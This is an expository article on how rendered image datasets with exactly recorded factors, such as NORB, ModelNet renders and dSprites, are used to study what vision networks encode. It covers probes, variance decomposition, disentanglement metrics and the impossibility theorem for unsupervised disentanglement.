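# Rendered image datasets with exact labels as a way to study what vision networks learn

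## Rendered images, exact labels and how they are used to study networks

A rendered image dataset is a collection of images that a program, called a renderer, has computed from numerical descriptions of scenes. Each description specifies properties such as which object is in the scene, where the camera is and how bright the lamp is. The dataset's maker chooses these values and stores them with the image. A property that the maker sets and records this way is called a factor, and its recorded value is an exact label because nobody had to estimate it from the image. Researchers use these datasets to find out which properties of a scene a vision network (a neural network that takes images as input) encodes, ignores or depends on.

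Photographs are poorly suited to this because their factors are correlated. Cows mostly stand on grass, and people photograph cars from the angles at which they usually see them. A network that labels a cow correctly may have relied on the animal, the pasture or both, and its accuracy doesn't show which. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence for cows on an alpine pasture, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

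They also measured the effect by training a classifier to recognize wild animals in pictures from automatic cameras. It got 19% of new pictures wrong at the places it had trained on and 41% at places it had not. But vegetation, light and camera angle all change at once in a new place, so the experiment shows that accuracy depends on place but not which part of the place matters. Most scientific experiments remove such confounds with controls, which large vision datasets have historically lacked, as Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) note in *ObjectNet*.

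### Turntables

The older way to control how images vary was to photograph objects on a turntable. For COIL-100, a 1996 dataset from Columbia University, researchers photographed 100 objects on a motorised turntable every 5 degrees, according to its dataset card on Hugging Face. The best-known successor is NORB, which LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) presented in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*. They photographed 50 toys from 36 azimuths (the angle around the object) and 9 elevations (the angle up or down), under 6 lighting conditions, with two cameras side by side, for a total of 194,400 images. They painted every toy the same bright green so that it could be identified only by its shape, not by its colour or surface pattern. To put the toys in front of other backgrounds, they had to cut each one and its shadow out of the photograph, as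 NYU's *NORB* project page shows step by step.

All this work produced only ten objects per category. Later turntable sets grew mainly in the number of pictures. Zhao and Itti (2016) report in *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* that iLab-20M has about 22 million pictures of only 704 objects. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) say such collections are difficult and costly to make and contain few styles of each object. They instead rendered 3D models from an existing database, which gave them 1,261 chairs.

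### The renderer as a function

Write z for the list of factor values and x for the image. The renderer is then a function g, and x = g(z). Its main ingredients are these:

- A mesh is the shape of an object, stored as a surface of small polygons. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 30 meshes of vehicles and street objects with about 9,900 triangles each on average.
- A material determines how the surface reflects light. Often it includes a texture, which is a flat image wrapped around the mesh.
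- Lights have a position or direction, a colour and a strength.
- The camera has a position, an orientation and an angle of view.

To turn a bus, the renderer multiplies every corner point v of its mesh by a rotation matrix R and adds a shift t, so v becomes Rv + t. This changes the bus's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera, which most datasets describe by azimuth, elevation, roll (tilt) and distance. The renderer then projects the triangles onto the image plane, keeps the nearest surface at each pixel, and computes that pixel's colour from the material and the light. The paint, the lamp and the background stay exactly the same, which a photographer can only approximate.

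A renderer has to work out which surface is nearest at each pixel, so with little extra work it can also output a depth map, which gives the distance to that surface, and an object mask, which shows which object the surface belongs to. NORB consists of photographs, so its masks had to be recovered from the images.

The maker can also combine factor values freely, so that animal and background are uncorrelated. Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, give the example of a network that recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum. If both images contain the same elephant in the same pose, the change of background caused the failure.

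### Four uses of the images

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for an image are that image's features at that layer, written as a vector h. Three of the four uses below involve a frozen network, one whose weights stay fixed after training.

The most direct use of rendered images is to vary a factor and watch the network's output. Alcorn and colleagues showed their rendered vehicles and street objects to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the photographs of ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). It named the object correctly in 83% of the views that are common in photographs. When they drew positions and rotations at random, its accuracy on the median object was 3%. Random poses include buses that are upside down or very far away, so the 3% is not a forecast for traffic. Perhaps more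 telling, a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees was in some cases enough to make a correct answer wrong.

Features are invariant to a factor if they stay the same while that factor changes. A network's outputs can be invariant even when its features are not, since it may represent the camera angle in most of its layers and discard it only at the end. Results from varying one factor alone hold only for the values at which the other factors were fixed. For this reason, *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) varies nine factors together and uses regression to estimate the influence of each.

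A linear probe tests whether a factor is present in a network's features, even if it doesn't affect the output. The researcher fits a linear map from the features h, ẑ = Wh + b, so that ẑ is close to the recorded value z on some of the images, then checks its predictions on the rest. For an angle, the usual targets are its cosine and sine, because 359° and 1° are neighbouring angles but far apart as numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared them to thermometers because they can be placed at every layer without altering what they measure.

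The usual score is R², the share of the factor's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z̄ is the mean of z, and the sums run over the test images. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new images.

A high R² doesn't by itself show that training put the factor into the features. The factor was already in the pixels, and a large random transformation of the pixels can make it easier to read. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of a small untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore compare their result with an untrained baseline, which is the same analysis run on the same network with random weights.

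Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared a random network with DINOv3, which learns from images without human labels. Probes trained to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes reached an R² of 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on the random one. However, the probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, which constrained the random network's features more because they vary less. Tuning the penalty to the data raised the random network's R² to 0.66, leaving a smaller gap.

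An object's apparent size and the position of its shadow may already reveal the camera's direction. To rule out such simpler explanations, *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) also fits probes to the network's input and to measurements like these.

**Splitting the variance of the features.** A probe goes from features to factor. One can also go the other way and see how much of the variation in the features each factor produces. Aubry and Russell illustrate this with a black rectangle on a white background, which they drew at 36 positions and in 12 aspect ratios, always with the same area. They subtracted the overall mean from the features and then averaged over all images that share a position, which leaves a part that depends on position alone. The same averaging for each aspect ratio gives a second part, and whatever these two don't cover is a residual, which belongs to particular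 combinations:

F(position, ratio) = F₁(position) + F₂(ratio) + Δ(position, ratio)

Because every position occurs with every aspect ratio, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. This requires the full grid of combinations, which sets of photographs almost never contain.

In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, position accounted for 50% of the variance in the features at the lowest of the three layers studied, and aspect ratio for about 10%. At the highest layer, position had fallen to 34% and aspect ratio had risen to 37%, so the later features depend more on the rectangle's shape and less on its position. These percentages depend on the range chosen for each factor. If the rectangle had moved over only a small part of the image, position would have accounted for a smaller share. A factor with a small share can still be present in the features, since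 a probe can detect it from a direction in which they hardly vary.

Researchers can also train a network on the rendered images instead of keeping it frozen, and use the exact labels to choose which images go into training. Bordes and colleagues rendered 70 animals on 64 backgrounds, in all combinations with several sizes, textures and camera angles. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. It classified more than 99% of the training images and 80% of the test images correctly. Other experiments include every animal and every background in training but hold out certain pairs. The labels can also be the training target, for instance when a network learns to report pose. These experiments show what a network can learn from a given set of images. Finding out what an existing network has learned from photographs requires one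 of the other analyses.

### What "exact" does not guarantee

An exact label is true of the scene, but it may be impossible to recover from the image. For example, a dataset can record the exact rotation of a plain sphere, even though every rotation produces the same image. No network can recover the rotation from that image, so a probe for it will score an R² of about 0.

The function g is then not injective, meaning that different values of z give the same x. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that a certain kind of training recovers the factors, but the proof requires g to be injective. The paper's rendered images are of a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way it is turned.

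Many objects are more symmetric than a teapot but less symmetric than a sphere. Murphy, Esteves and colleagues (2021) point out in *Implicit-PDF* that a cube looks the same in 24 orientations and a plain cylinder in infinitely many. They also rendered a cylinder with a single mark. The image shows the cylinder's orientation when the mark faces the camera, but only narrows down the possibilities when the mark is at the back, as with a coffee cup whose handle is hidden. In *Alignist* (2024), a method that estimates orientation from shape and surface appearance, the part that works on shape learned only that all orientations of a marked sphere are equally likely.

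An object's symmetry can make a probe's results badly misleading. Suppose a plain cube stands on a table and a probe is trained to predict the cosine and sine of its azimuth θ. The image is the same for θ, θ + 90°, θ + 180° and θ + 270°, so the best prediction under squared error is the average over those four angles, which is zero for both targets. The probe scores an R² of 0 even if the network encodes the cube's orientation perfectly up to a quarter turn. Training the probe to predict the cosine and sine of 4θ instead would reveal that encoding. A low score is therefore little evidence about a network until one has checked that the image determines the label.

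Labels also depend on conventions. In NORB each toy started in its own initial pose, so "0 degrees" can mean facing left for one animal and partly to the right for another. The angles accurately record each toy's rotation from its starting pose, but they can't be used to compare orientations between toys. Meshes from the internet have the same problem, and Aubry and Russell had to align their models by hand so that a given azimuth meant the same orientation for every chair.

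Finally, rendered images with exact labels still differ from photographs in texture, lighting and clutter. This domain gap may keep findings on rendered images from holding on real ones. Alcorn and colleagues tried to keep it small by buying about 100 3D models and using only the best 30. Inception-v3 scored 83% on common views of these objects, slightly above its 77% on ImageNet's own photographs, though the rendered test had only 30 kinds of object and a plain background. This is decent evidence that the classifier could recognize rendered objects, and that its failures on odd poses were due to the poses rather than the rendering.

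## Rendered chairs and cars, and how much of a network's response each factor explains

Aubry and Russell applied the variance split to real object shapes as well as to rectangles. They took 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets from ModelNet, a database of 3D models sorted by class. They also treated the choice of chair in each image as a factor, which they called style. They could then measure how much of a network's response depends on the particular chair, and how much on its colour, its size in the image or the viewing angle.

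Each experiment varies style and one other factor, in all combinations. The rotation experiment shows every object from 36 azimuths at a fixed elevation of 10 degrees, which makes 45,396 images of chairs alone. The other experiments use 36 positions in the image, 40 sizes, 36 positions of the lamp, and 125 colours for either the object or the background. These experiments show the objects only from the front to save computing time, so the shares for colour, for example, might be different for chairs seen from behind.

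Aubry and Russell gave these images to three trained networks, AlexNet, Places and VGG. Places has the same architecture as AlexNet but learned to recognise scenes instead of objects, so differences between the two should come from training. VGG, from Oxford, learned to recognise objects with a somewhat different architecture. In each network, they looked at the last layers before the output. Each unit in pool5 still responds to one region of the image. The next two layers, fc6 and fc7, combine information from the whole image, and the final classification uses fc7.

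### Deriving the shares

The split has the same form as for the rectangle, with a style s and a view v as the factors. Aubry and Russell call the averages F₁(s) and F₂(v) marginal features. The residual is what they leave of F(s, v), the features minus their overall mean:

Δ(s, v) = F(s, v) − F₁(s) − F₂(v)

The variance of a feature vector with mean zero is its average squared length. Squaring the sum F₁ + F₂ + Δ gives three squares and three cross terms, so the variances add up if every cross term averages to zero:

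- F₁ · F₂ averages to zero because every style occurs with every view. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, and both averages are zero.
- F₁ · Δ averages to zero for each style separately. Fix s and average Δ over the views: F(s, v) averages to F₁(s), F₂(v) averages to zero, and F₁(s) − F₁(s) = 0.
- F₂ · Δ averages to zero by the same argument, with a fixed view and an average over styles.

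This leaves

var(F) = var(F₁) + var(F₂) + var(Δ)

and dividing by var(F) turns the three terms into shares that sum to 1.

The derivation assumes nothing about the network. But if most of the armchairs faced left, F₁ and F₂ would be correlated, and either factor could explain some of the same variance. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, handles this overlap by reporting both the variance each factor explains alone and the variance it adds to what the other factors already explain.

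A single unit and a 2 × 2 grid are enough to see the split at work. Suppose the unit gives these responses to two chairs from two views:

| | View 1 | View 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Style B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Mean | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The four responses differ from the overall mean of 5 by −4, −2, 0 and 6, so the total variance is (16 + 4 + 0 + 36) / 4 = 14. The style means lie 3 below and 3 above the overall mean, which gives a variance of 9. The view means lie 2 below and 2 above, which gives a variance of 4. Adding the two effects to the overall mean predicts responses of 0, 4, 6 and 10. The actual responses differ from these by 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the residual has a variance of 1. Style accounts for 64% of the total variance, view for 29% and the residual for 7%.

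### What a large residual means

The residual in this example exists because turning chair A raises the response by 2 while turning chair B raises it by 6. If turning had the same effect on both, the residual would be zero. The residual contains no noise, since the renderer returns the same image every time it gets the same numbers. A large residual therefore means that the effect of turning depends heavily on the chair, and that adding a style part and a view part can't predict the features of a new combination.

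A network can still retain both style and view when the residual share is large. For example, a unit might respond with 0 and 4 to two views of chair A, and with 4 and 0 to the same views of chair B. The mean response is 2 for each chair and each view, the same as the overall mean, so style and view each have a share of zero and the residual has 100%. Yet the response changes by 4 whenever either chair turns from one view to the other.

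For the same reason, a factor's share understates how much the features change when only that factor changes. In the 2 × 2 example, turning chair A produces a variance of 1 and turning chair B produces 9. The average is 5, which is the view's 4 plus the residual's 1. In sensitivity analysis, the view's share, 4/14, is its ordinary Sobol index, and 5/14 is its total Sobol index. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, compute both indices for units of AlexNet and two other older networks under image distortions.

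With three or more factors, one can split the residual into a part for each pair of factors and a part for each larger group. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) does this for the activations of language models. Aubry and Russell vary at most two factors of their 3D models at once, so their residual is a single interaction.

### Viewpoint gives way to style

The table shows how the shares change from pool5 to fc7. The "Viewpoint" figures are averages over the experiments on rotation, position and size, and all figures are averages over the five classes.

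| Network | Viewpoint | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% → 15.6% | 28.2% → 49.4% | 45.0% → 35.0% |
| Places | 26.8% → 17.8% | 26.8% → 49.4% | 46.8% → 32.9% |
| VGG | 21.2% → 12.3% | 26.4% → 56.2% | 52.4% → 31.5% |

In every network, viewpoint explains less of the response in later layers and style explains more. Aubry and Russell take this as support for the common intuition that later layers are more invariant to viewpoint. The residual also shrinks, so the effects of style and viewpoint are closer to additive in later layers. They found that the residual shrinks in the same way in GoogLeNet, a much deeper network.

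"Viewpoint" here combines an object's position in the image, its size and its rotation. Their *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* lists each class and factor separately. When its AlexNet figures are averaged over the five classes, position's share falls from 42% to 19%, size's from 21% to 17%, and rotation's from 17% to 11%. Position therefore accounts for about 70% of the decline. This is the least surprising part, because moving an object across the image makes different units of pool5 respond, while fc6 and fc7 can combine responses from different positions. (The averages also suggest that the published table swaps the pool5 viewpoint entries of AlexNet and Places, which differ by 0.4 points.)

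Rotation's share falls only modestly, and the network remains far from invariant to it. In the rotation experiment, style alone accounts for 48% of the variance at fc7, AlexNet's last layer before the output. The other 52% is rotation plus residual, the total index for rotation, which measures variation between images of the same object turned to different angles. At pool5 that figure is 69%.

The results also differ between classes. At pool5, rotation accounts for 36% of AlexNet's variance for cars but only 9% for chairs. The 1,261 chairs are more varied than the 485 cars, so style accounts for a larger share of the variance (43% against 20%) and leaves less for the other factors. The lower figure for chairs therefore doesn't show that AlexNet responds only weakly to their rotation. Comparing layers within one class is safer because the images are identical.

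The share of the response that each factor explains also doesn't show which views the network represents similarly. To examine this, Aubry and Russell plotted the marginal features of the 3D models along the directions in which those features vary most. In pool5, cars facing left and right lie close together, while chairs facing left and right lie far apart. By fc6, the distinction between left and right has largely disappeared for both classes. Some of what looks like a general loss of viewpoint information therefore comes from the network starting to represent mirror images similarly.

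### Colour, and the effect of training on scenes

Colour doesn't follow the pattern. In AlexNet, the object's colour accounts for about the same share at pool5 (23.2%) and fc7 (24.0%), and the background's colour drops only from 17.3% to 14.4%. In Places, both shares rise with depth, from 23.4% to 34.9% for the object and from 24.3% to 35.1% for the background. The two networks have the same architecture, so this is fairly good evidence that training on scenes makes colour matter more. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour reveals more about the type of a scene than about the category of an object, which seems plausible, although they didn't test it.

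Later layers separate viewpoint and style better, but this does not hold for every pair of factors. In VGG, the background colour's share rises from 9.1% to 14.3%, even though the network learned to recognise objects, a task for which background colour should be mostly irrelevant. In AlexNet, the residual grows slightly in both colour experiments, from about 20% to about 24%.

### Do the photographs agree?

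These results come from rendered images of matte objects on plain backgrounds, and none of the three networks was trained on such images. Aubry and Russell checked them against photographs in two ways.

They couldn't split the variance by factor for ordinary photographs, because nobody had set the factors in them. Instead, they plotted ImageNet photographs of cars and chairs along the directions for style and orientation that they had found in AlexNet's pool5 using the renders. The photographs were arranged similarly to the renders. This comparison was made by eye, and it doesn't show whether viewpoint's share of the variance also falls in layers closer to the output for photographs.

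For the other check, they took 1,000 photographs of chairs and searched for the most similar render of each among 144 views of each of the 1,261 models. They measured similarity by the dot product of AlexNet's features. If the best match faced the same way as the photographed chair, the features represented orientation similarly in photographs and renders. The match was within 20 degrees of the correct orientation for 60% of the photographs with pool5 features, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. Guessing uniformly at random would succeed 11% of the time. Where the pool5 match had the right orientation, they also asked people to compare the chairs' styles. The judges agreed that the style match was at least fair in 75% of these cases and exact in 18%.

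The drop from 60% to 26% fits the shares well but has the same weakness. A dot product depends mostly on the directions in which features vary most, and at fc7 those directions correspond to style. A chair with the right style but the wrong orientation can therefore score higher than one with the right orientation but the wrong style, even if fc7 still encodes orientation in a direction with less variation. So orientation has less influence on fc7 features, but this test can't show how much information about it has been lost.

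### Newer networks

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is now outdated. Later work supports the 2015 finding that trained networks separate the factors of a scene, but the finding that viewpoint has less influence on layers closer to the output is much less certain.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024), which compared many trained networks, most of them ResNet-50s, with a ResNet-50 with random weights. Aubry and Russell had no untrained baseline. Lindsey and Issa started with 100 scenes, each an object on a photographic background, and made ten versions of each scene for each of four factors: object pose, background, lighting (imitated by changing colours) and camera viewpoint (imitated by cropping). They measured how much of the variance in the layer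 before the output each factor produced. Training typically made the features more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to pose and viewpoint.

This doesn't directly contradict the 2015 numbers, because a factor's share can fall from layer to layer inside a trained network and still end up higher than in an untrained one. The measure is also relative, so some of pose's gain may only reflect the smaller contribution of background and lighting. But the result weakens the idea that learning to recognise objects consists of discarding information about viewpoint.

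Training did increase what Lindsey and Issa call factorization for all four factors. Factorization is the fraction of a factor's variance that lies outside the main directions along which the other factors move the features. High factorization is different from a small residual. In the 2 × 2 example, the residual could be zero and the unit would still mix style and view, since both change the same number. With many units, style and view can each have their own directions, so a later layer can read one without interference from the other.

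In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) come closest to repeating the variance split on current networks. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO up to its third version, which learns from images alone. As in 2015, they averaged the features over all images that share a factor value. On three image sets with recorded factors, the sum of these averages explained 40% to 60% of the variance, against 12% to 42% for random weights. The averages for different factors also pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Their mean absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones, was about 0.1 in the trained networks and 0.32 in the random one. This agrees with Lindsey and Issa's findings for older networks.

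The residual of 40% to 60% isn't comparable to the 35% in AlexNet's fc7, because Uselis and colleagues varied four to seven factors at once, kept only the part of the features that linear probes for the factors use, and rescaled it to vary equally in every direction. One of their toy examples shows why the rescaling is useful. The features contain no information about one of two factors, yet the sum of averages explains 99% of the variance because the other factor moves the features so far. After rescaling, it explains 56%. Aubry and Russell didn't rescale, so a few strong directions may dominate their shares as well.

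Even the comparison with random weights depends on such choices. Kutluozen and colleagues predict features from factors with a linear map, and they find that the sign of the difference can change with how they code the factor values.

Uselis and colleagues report the shares only for finished embeddings, not layer by layer. Galella and colleagues find that camera distance and elevation cause most recognition failures in both old and new networks, but their regression is on the networks' outputs. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) does examine current networks layer by layer, but it tests whether a layer's features reveal that two images show the same object, rotated. For one type of object, named after the figures in Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation experiments, only two deep layers of the DINOv3 Huge model retained the necessary information. In AlexNet, by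 contrast, the earliest of the three layers was the best at matching orientation. The tasks are too different to call this a reversal, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that depth removes viewpoint information.

None of these studies splits the variance between style and rotation at every layer of a current network, so the 2015 trend remains untested in current networks. Aubry and Russell's analysis code and rendered images are public, and repeating the analysis on DINOv3 would be fairly simple.

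## dSprites and whether a network can separate factors without labels

Lindsey and Issa, and later Uselis and colleagues, found that trained networks respond to different factors along different directions of their features, but they needed the recorded factor values to find those directions. Many researchers have hoped for a network that learns from images alone to give each factor its own coordinate, so that one number follows an object's position and another its size. They call such a representation disentangled. Researchers often test for it with dSprites, a set of simple 2D shapes that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built as a "unit test", a programmer's term for a small check of a single function.

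Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white square, ellipse or heart on black. The shape appears in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images and leaves the factors exactly uncorrelated. Colour is officially a sixth factor, but it's always white. Matthey and colleagues added no noise and chose the smallest steps between values that still made every image different.

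### The square's orientation

The 40 orientations are evenly spaced from 0° to 360°, according to *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024). If they include both ends, neighbouring values are 360/39 ≈ 9.2° apart, and turning a square by ten steps changes its label by 92.3°. But a square looks the same after a 90° turn, so the image changes only as much as it would after a 2.3° turn, which moves the corners by about a pixel at most. A network can therefore treat the two images as the same with almost no error. An ellipse repeats after 180° and a heart only after a full turn, so the number of distinguishable orientations depends on the shape. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) gives this mismatch between label and image as the reason orientation is the hardest dSprites factor to encode.

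This limits how high some scores can go. Forty equally likely orientations carry log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If near-identical images count as the same, a square leaves four possible orientations, or 2 bits unknown, while an ellipse leaves 1 bit unknown and a heart leaves none. The average across the three shapes is 1 bit. Even a network that encodes everything visible about the orientation captures only 4.3 of the 5.3 bits, or 81%, so a score that divides by the full 5.3 penalizes the network for information missing from the images.

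### How β-VAE works

The shapes were the test bed for a method that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced in *β-VAE*. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and to rebuild the images from them. For each training image x:

1. An encoder network computes a mean μ and a spread σ for each of ten coordinates.
2. The program draws each coordinate at random from the Gaussian with that mean and spread. The ten draws form the code h.
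3. A decoder network computes from h, for every pixel, the probability that it is white.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase

L = E[log p(x | h)] − β · KL(q(h | x) ‖ p(h))

The first term is the log-probability of the true image under the decoder's output, averaged over the random draws. It is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's Gaussian for this image, q(h | x), lies from a standard Gaussian p(h) with mean 0 and spread 1. For one coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information. To carry information, a coordinate has to move its mean or narrow its spread, and β sets how heavily that is penalized. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on the 2D shapes.

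In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation for why a higher β should separate the factors. They split the average penalty into three parts: the information that the code carries about the image, the statistical dependence between coordinates (its "total correlation"), and the distance of each coordinate's overall distribution from a standard Gaussian. They argue that penalizing total correlation separates the factors, because the factors in the data are themselves independent. Penalizing information is mostly harmful, because it blurs the reconstructions and, if β is too high, prevents the code from representing all the factors. Their variant, β-TCVAE, increases the penalty on total correlation alone.

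### Two scores for separation

Without labels, a researcher can only change one coordinate at a time and look at what the decoder draws. Known factors allow a measurement. The classifier score of Higgins and colleagues works like this:

1. Choose one factor at random, say size.
2. Make L pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size, while all other factors vary at random.
3. Encode both images, take the absolute difference of their mean codes in every coordinate, and average these differences over the L pairs.
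4. Train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from the averaged differences. Its accuracy on new examples is the score.

If one coordinate encodes only size, its difference is close to zero whenever size is the fixed factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor. β-VAE scored 99.2% on the shapes, an ordinary VAE 61.6%, and an untrained VAE 44.1%. The score leaves out shape, so guessing among the four remaining factors would give 25%. Principal component analysis, which only finds the directions along which the pixels vary most, reached 84.9%. A high score on images this simple may therefore be easier to achieve than it seems.

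Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(h_j; z_k) is the number of bits by which knowing coordinate h_j reduces the uncertainty about factor z_k. For each factor, one takes the coordinate with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy H(z_k), its total uncertainty in bits. MIG is the average over the K factors:

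MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(h_best; z_k) − I(h_second; z_k)] / H(z_k)

The table uses an example with four images, one for each combination of position z₁ and size z₂, which are each 0 or 1. It compares four possible two-coordinate codes by their classifier score, assuming many pairs per average, and by the R² of linear probes for the two factors.

| Code (h₁, h₂) | Classifier score | MIG | Probe R² for z₁ and z₂ |
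|---|---|---|---|
| z₁, z₂ | 100% | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| z₁, z₁ + z₂ | 100% | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ | 50% | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 2z₁ + z₂, 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

In the code (z₁, z₁ + z₂), h₁ determines position, so it carries 1 bit about it. The sum h₂ determines position only when it is 0 or 2, which happens for half of the images, so it carries 0.5 bits and the gap for position is 0.5. For size, h₁ carries no information and h₂ carries 0.5 bits, so that gap is also 0.5. The classifier score doesn't reflect the mixing, because h₁ stays constant when position is fixed and varies when size is fixed, which is enough for the classifier to identify the fixed factor.

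In the code (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂), fixing either factor produces the same average differences, so the classifier can only guess which one was fixed. Linear probes still recover both factors perfectly. Disentanglement therefore requires more than a high probe score, because the factors must be encoded in separate coordinates.

The code in the last row stores both factors in a single number, which only the probes reveal. It still gets full marks on both scores. *FAVAE* (2019) warns of this flaw in MIG. The classifier also succeeds, because h₁ differs by 0.5 on average when position is fixed and by 1 when size is fixed.

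The scores also rank real networks differently. Among 200 β-VAEs that Chen and colleagues trained, one ranked above 75% of the models on the classifier score but above only about 25% on MIG. Its coordinates for position were mixed, and two of its coordinates encoded rotation in opposite directions.

MIG can also give a low score to a sensible encoding. The rotation coordinates that Higgins and colleagues found in their β-VAE behaved like a cosine and a sine, which is a reasonable way to encode an angle. If each carries about the same amount of information about rotation, the gap for rotation is close to zero even when no other factor interferes. This and the symmetry of the square and the ellipse probably help explain why the best models of Chen and colleagues scored only 0.53 on dSprites.

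### The impossibility theorem

β-VAE's 99% looked like evidence that images alone can reveal the factors behind them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that they can't, unless the method or the data bring in further assumptions. Suppose there are at least two factors, that they are independent, and that their joint distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor.

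The idea is easiest to see with two independent standard Gaussian factors. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round and a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45° gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

which are again two independent standard Gaussians, although each one mixes position and size. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. On a uniform grid it's simpler still: any reshuffling of dSprites' 1,024 positions leaves them all equally likely.

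The renderer turns the factors z into an image, x = g(z). A second renderer, g′, could take u and v as its inputs, convert them back to position and size, and draw the same image. Both renderers would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the images alone can't show whether position and size or u and v are the "true" factors. A code that is disentangled for one pair is mixed for the other.

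The theorem allows β-VAE to succeed on dSprites, but it implies that any success comes from something other than the distribution of the images, such as a network and a training objective that happen to suit these shapes. Labels can also influence the result if β is chosen with the score from Higgins and colleagues, as they suggest when some labels are available.

### 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models to test how reliable such success is. They trained six methods, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets, using six regularisation strengths (values of β, for instance) and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training. Four of the datasets were dSprites and variants with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

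The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Strength added 22 points, bringing the total to 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. The method alone therefore mattered almost as much as the seed and more than strength. The usual summary, that seeds and settings matter more than the method, is right for the two combined.

The random seed is a harder problem because nobody can choose a good one in advance. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs, such as reconstruction error, that would identify a good run without labels, and found no clear pattern. They also tested whether the settings that did best on one dataset and score would still do well after retraining. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, those settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%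 when the score was different too, which is barely better than chance.

Two further findings count against the methods. The penalties made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, but for most methods the mean codes, which researchers use as the representation, became more correlated as the penalty grew. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably reduce the number of examples a classifier needed to learn the factors, though that had been one of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues are cautious about the second result because few of their models were well disentangled.

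### What restores separation

One solution is to use a few labels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that on dSprites, MIG computed from 100 labelled images generally agreed with the test scores well enough to pick out good runs. If labelling is expensive, rough labels for many factors seem more useful than precise labels for a few.

Pairs of unlabeled images can also help. Suppose two images differ only in position. In a disentangled code one coordinate changes, but in the rotated code both u and v change. A method that looks for codes in which few coordinates change between paired images can therefore rule out the rotation. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this and related approaches, such as recording the time or place of each image, or intervening on a factor. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem on contrastive training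 also relies on pairs of related images.

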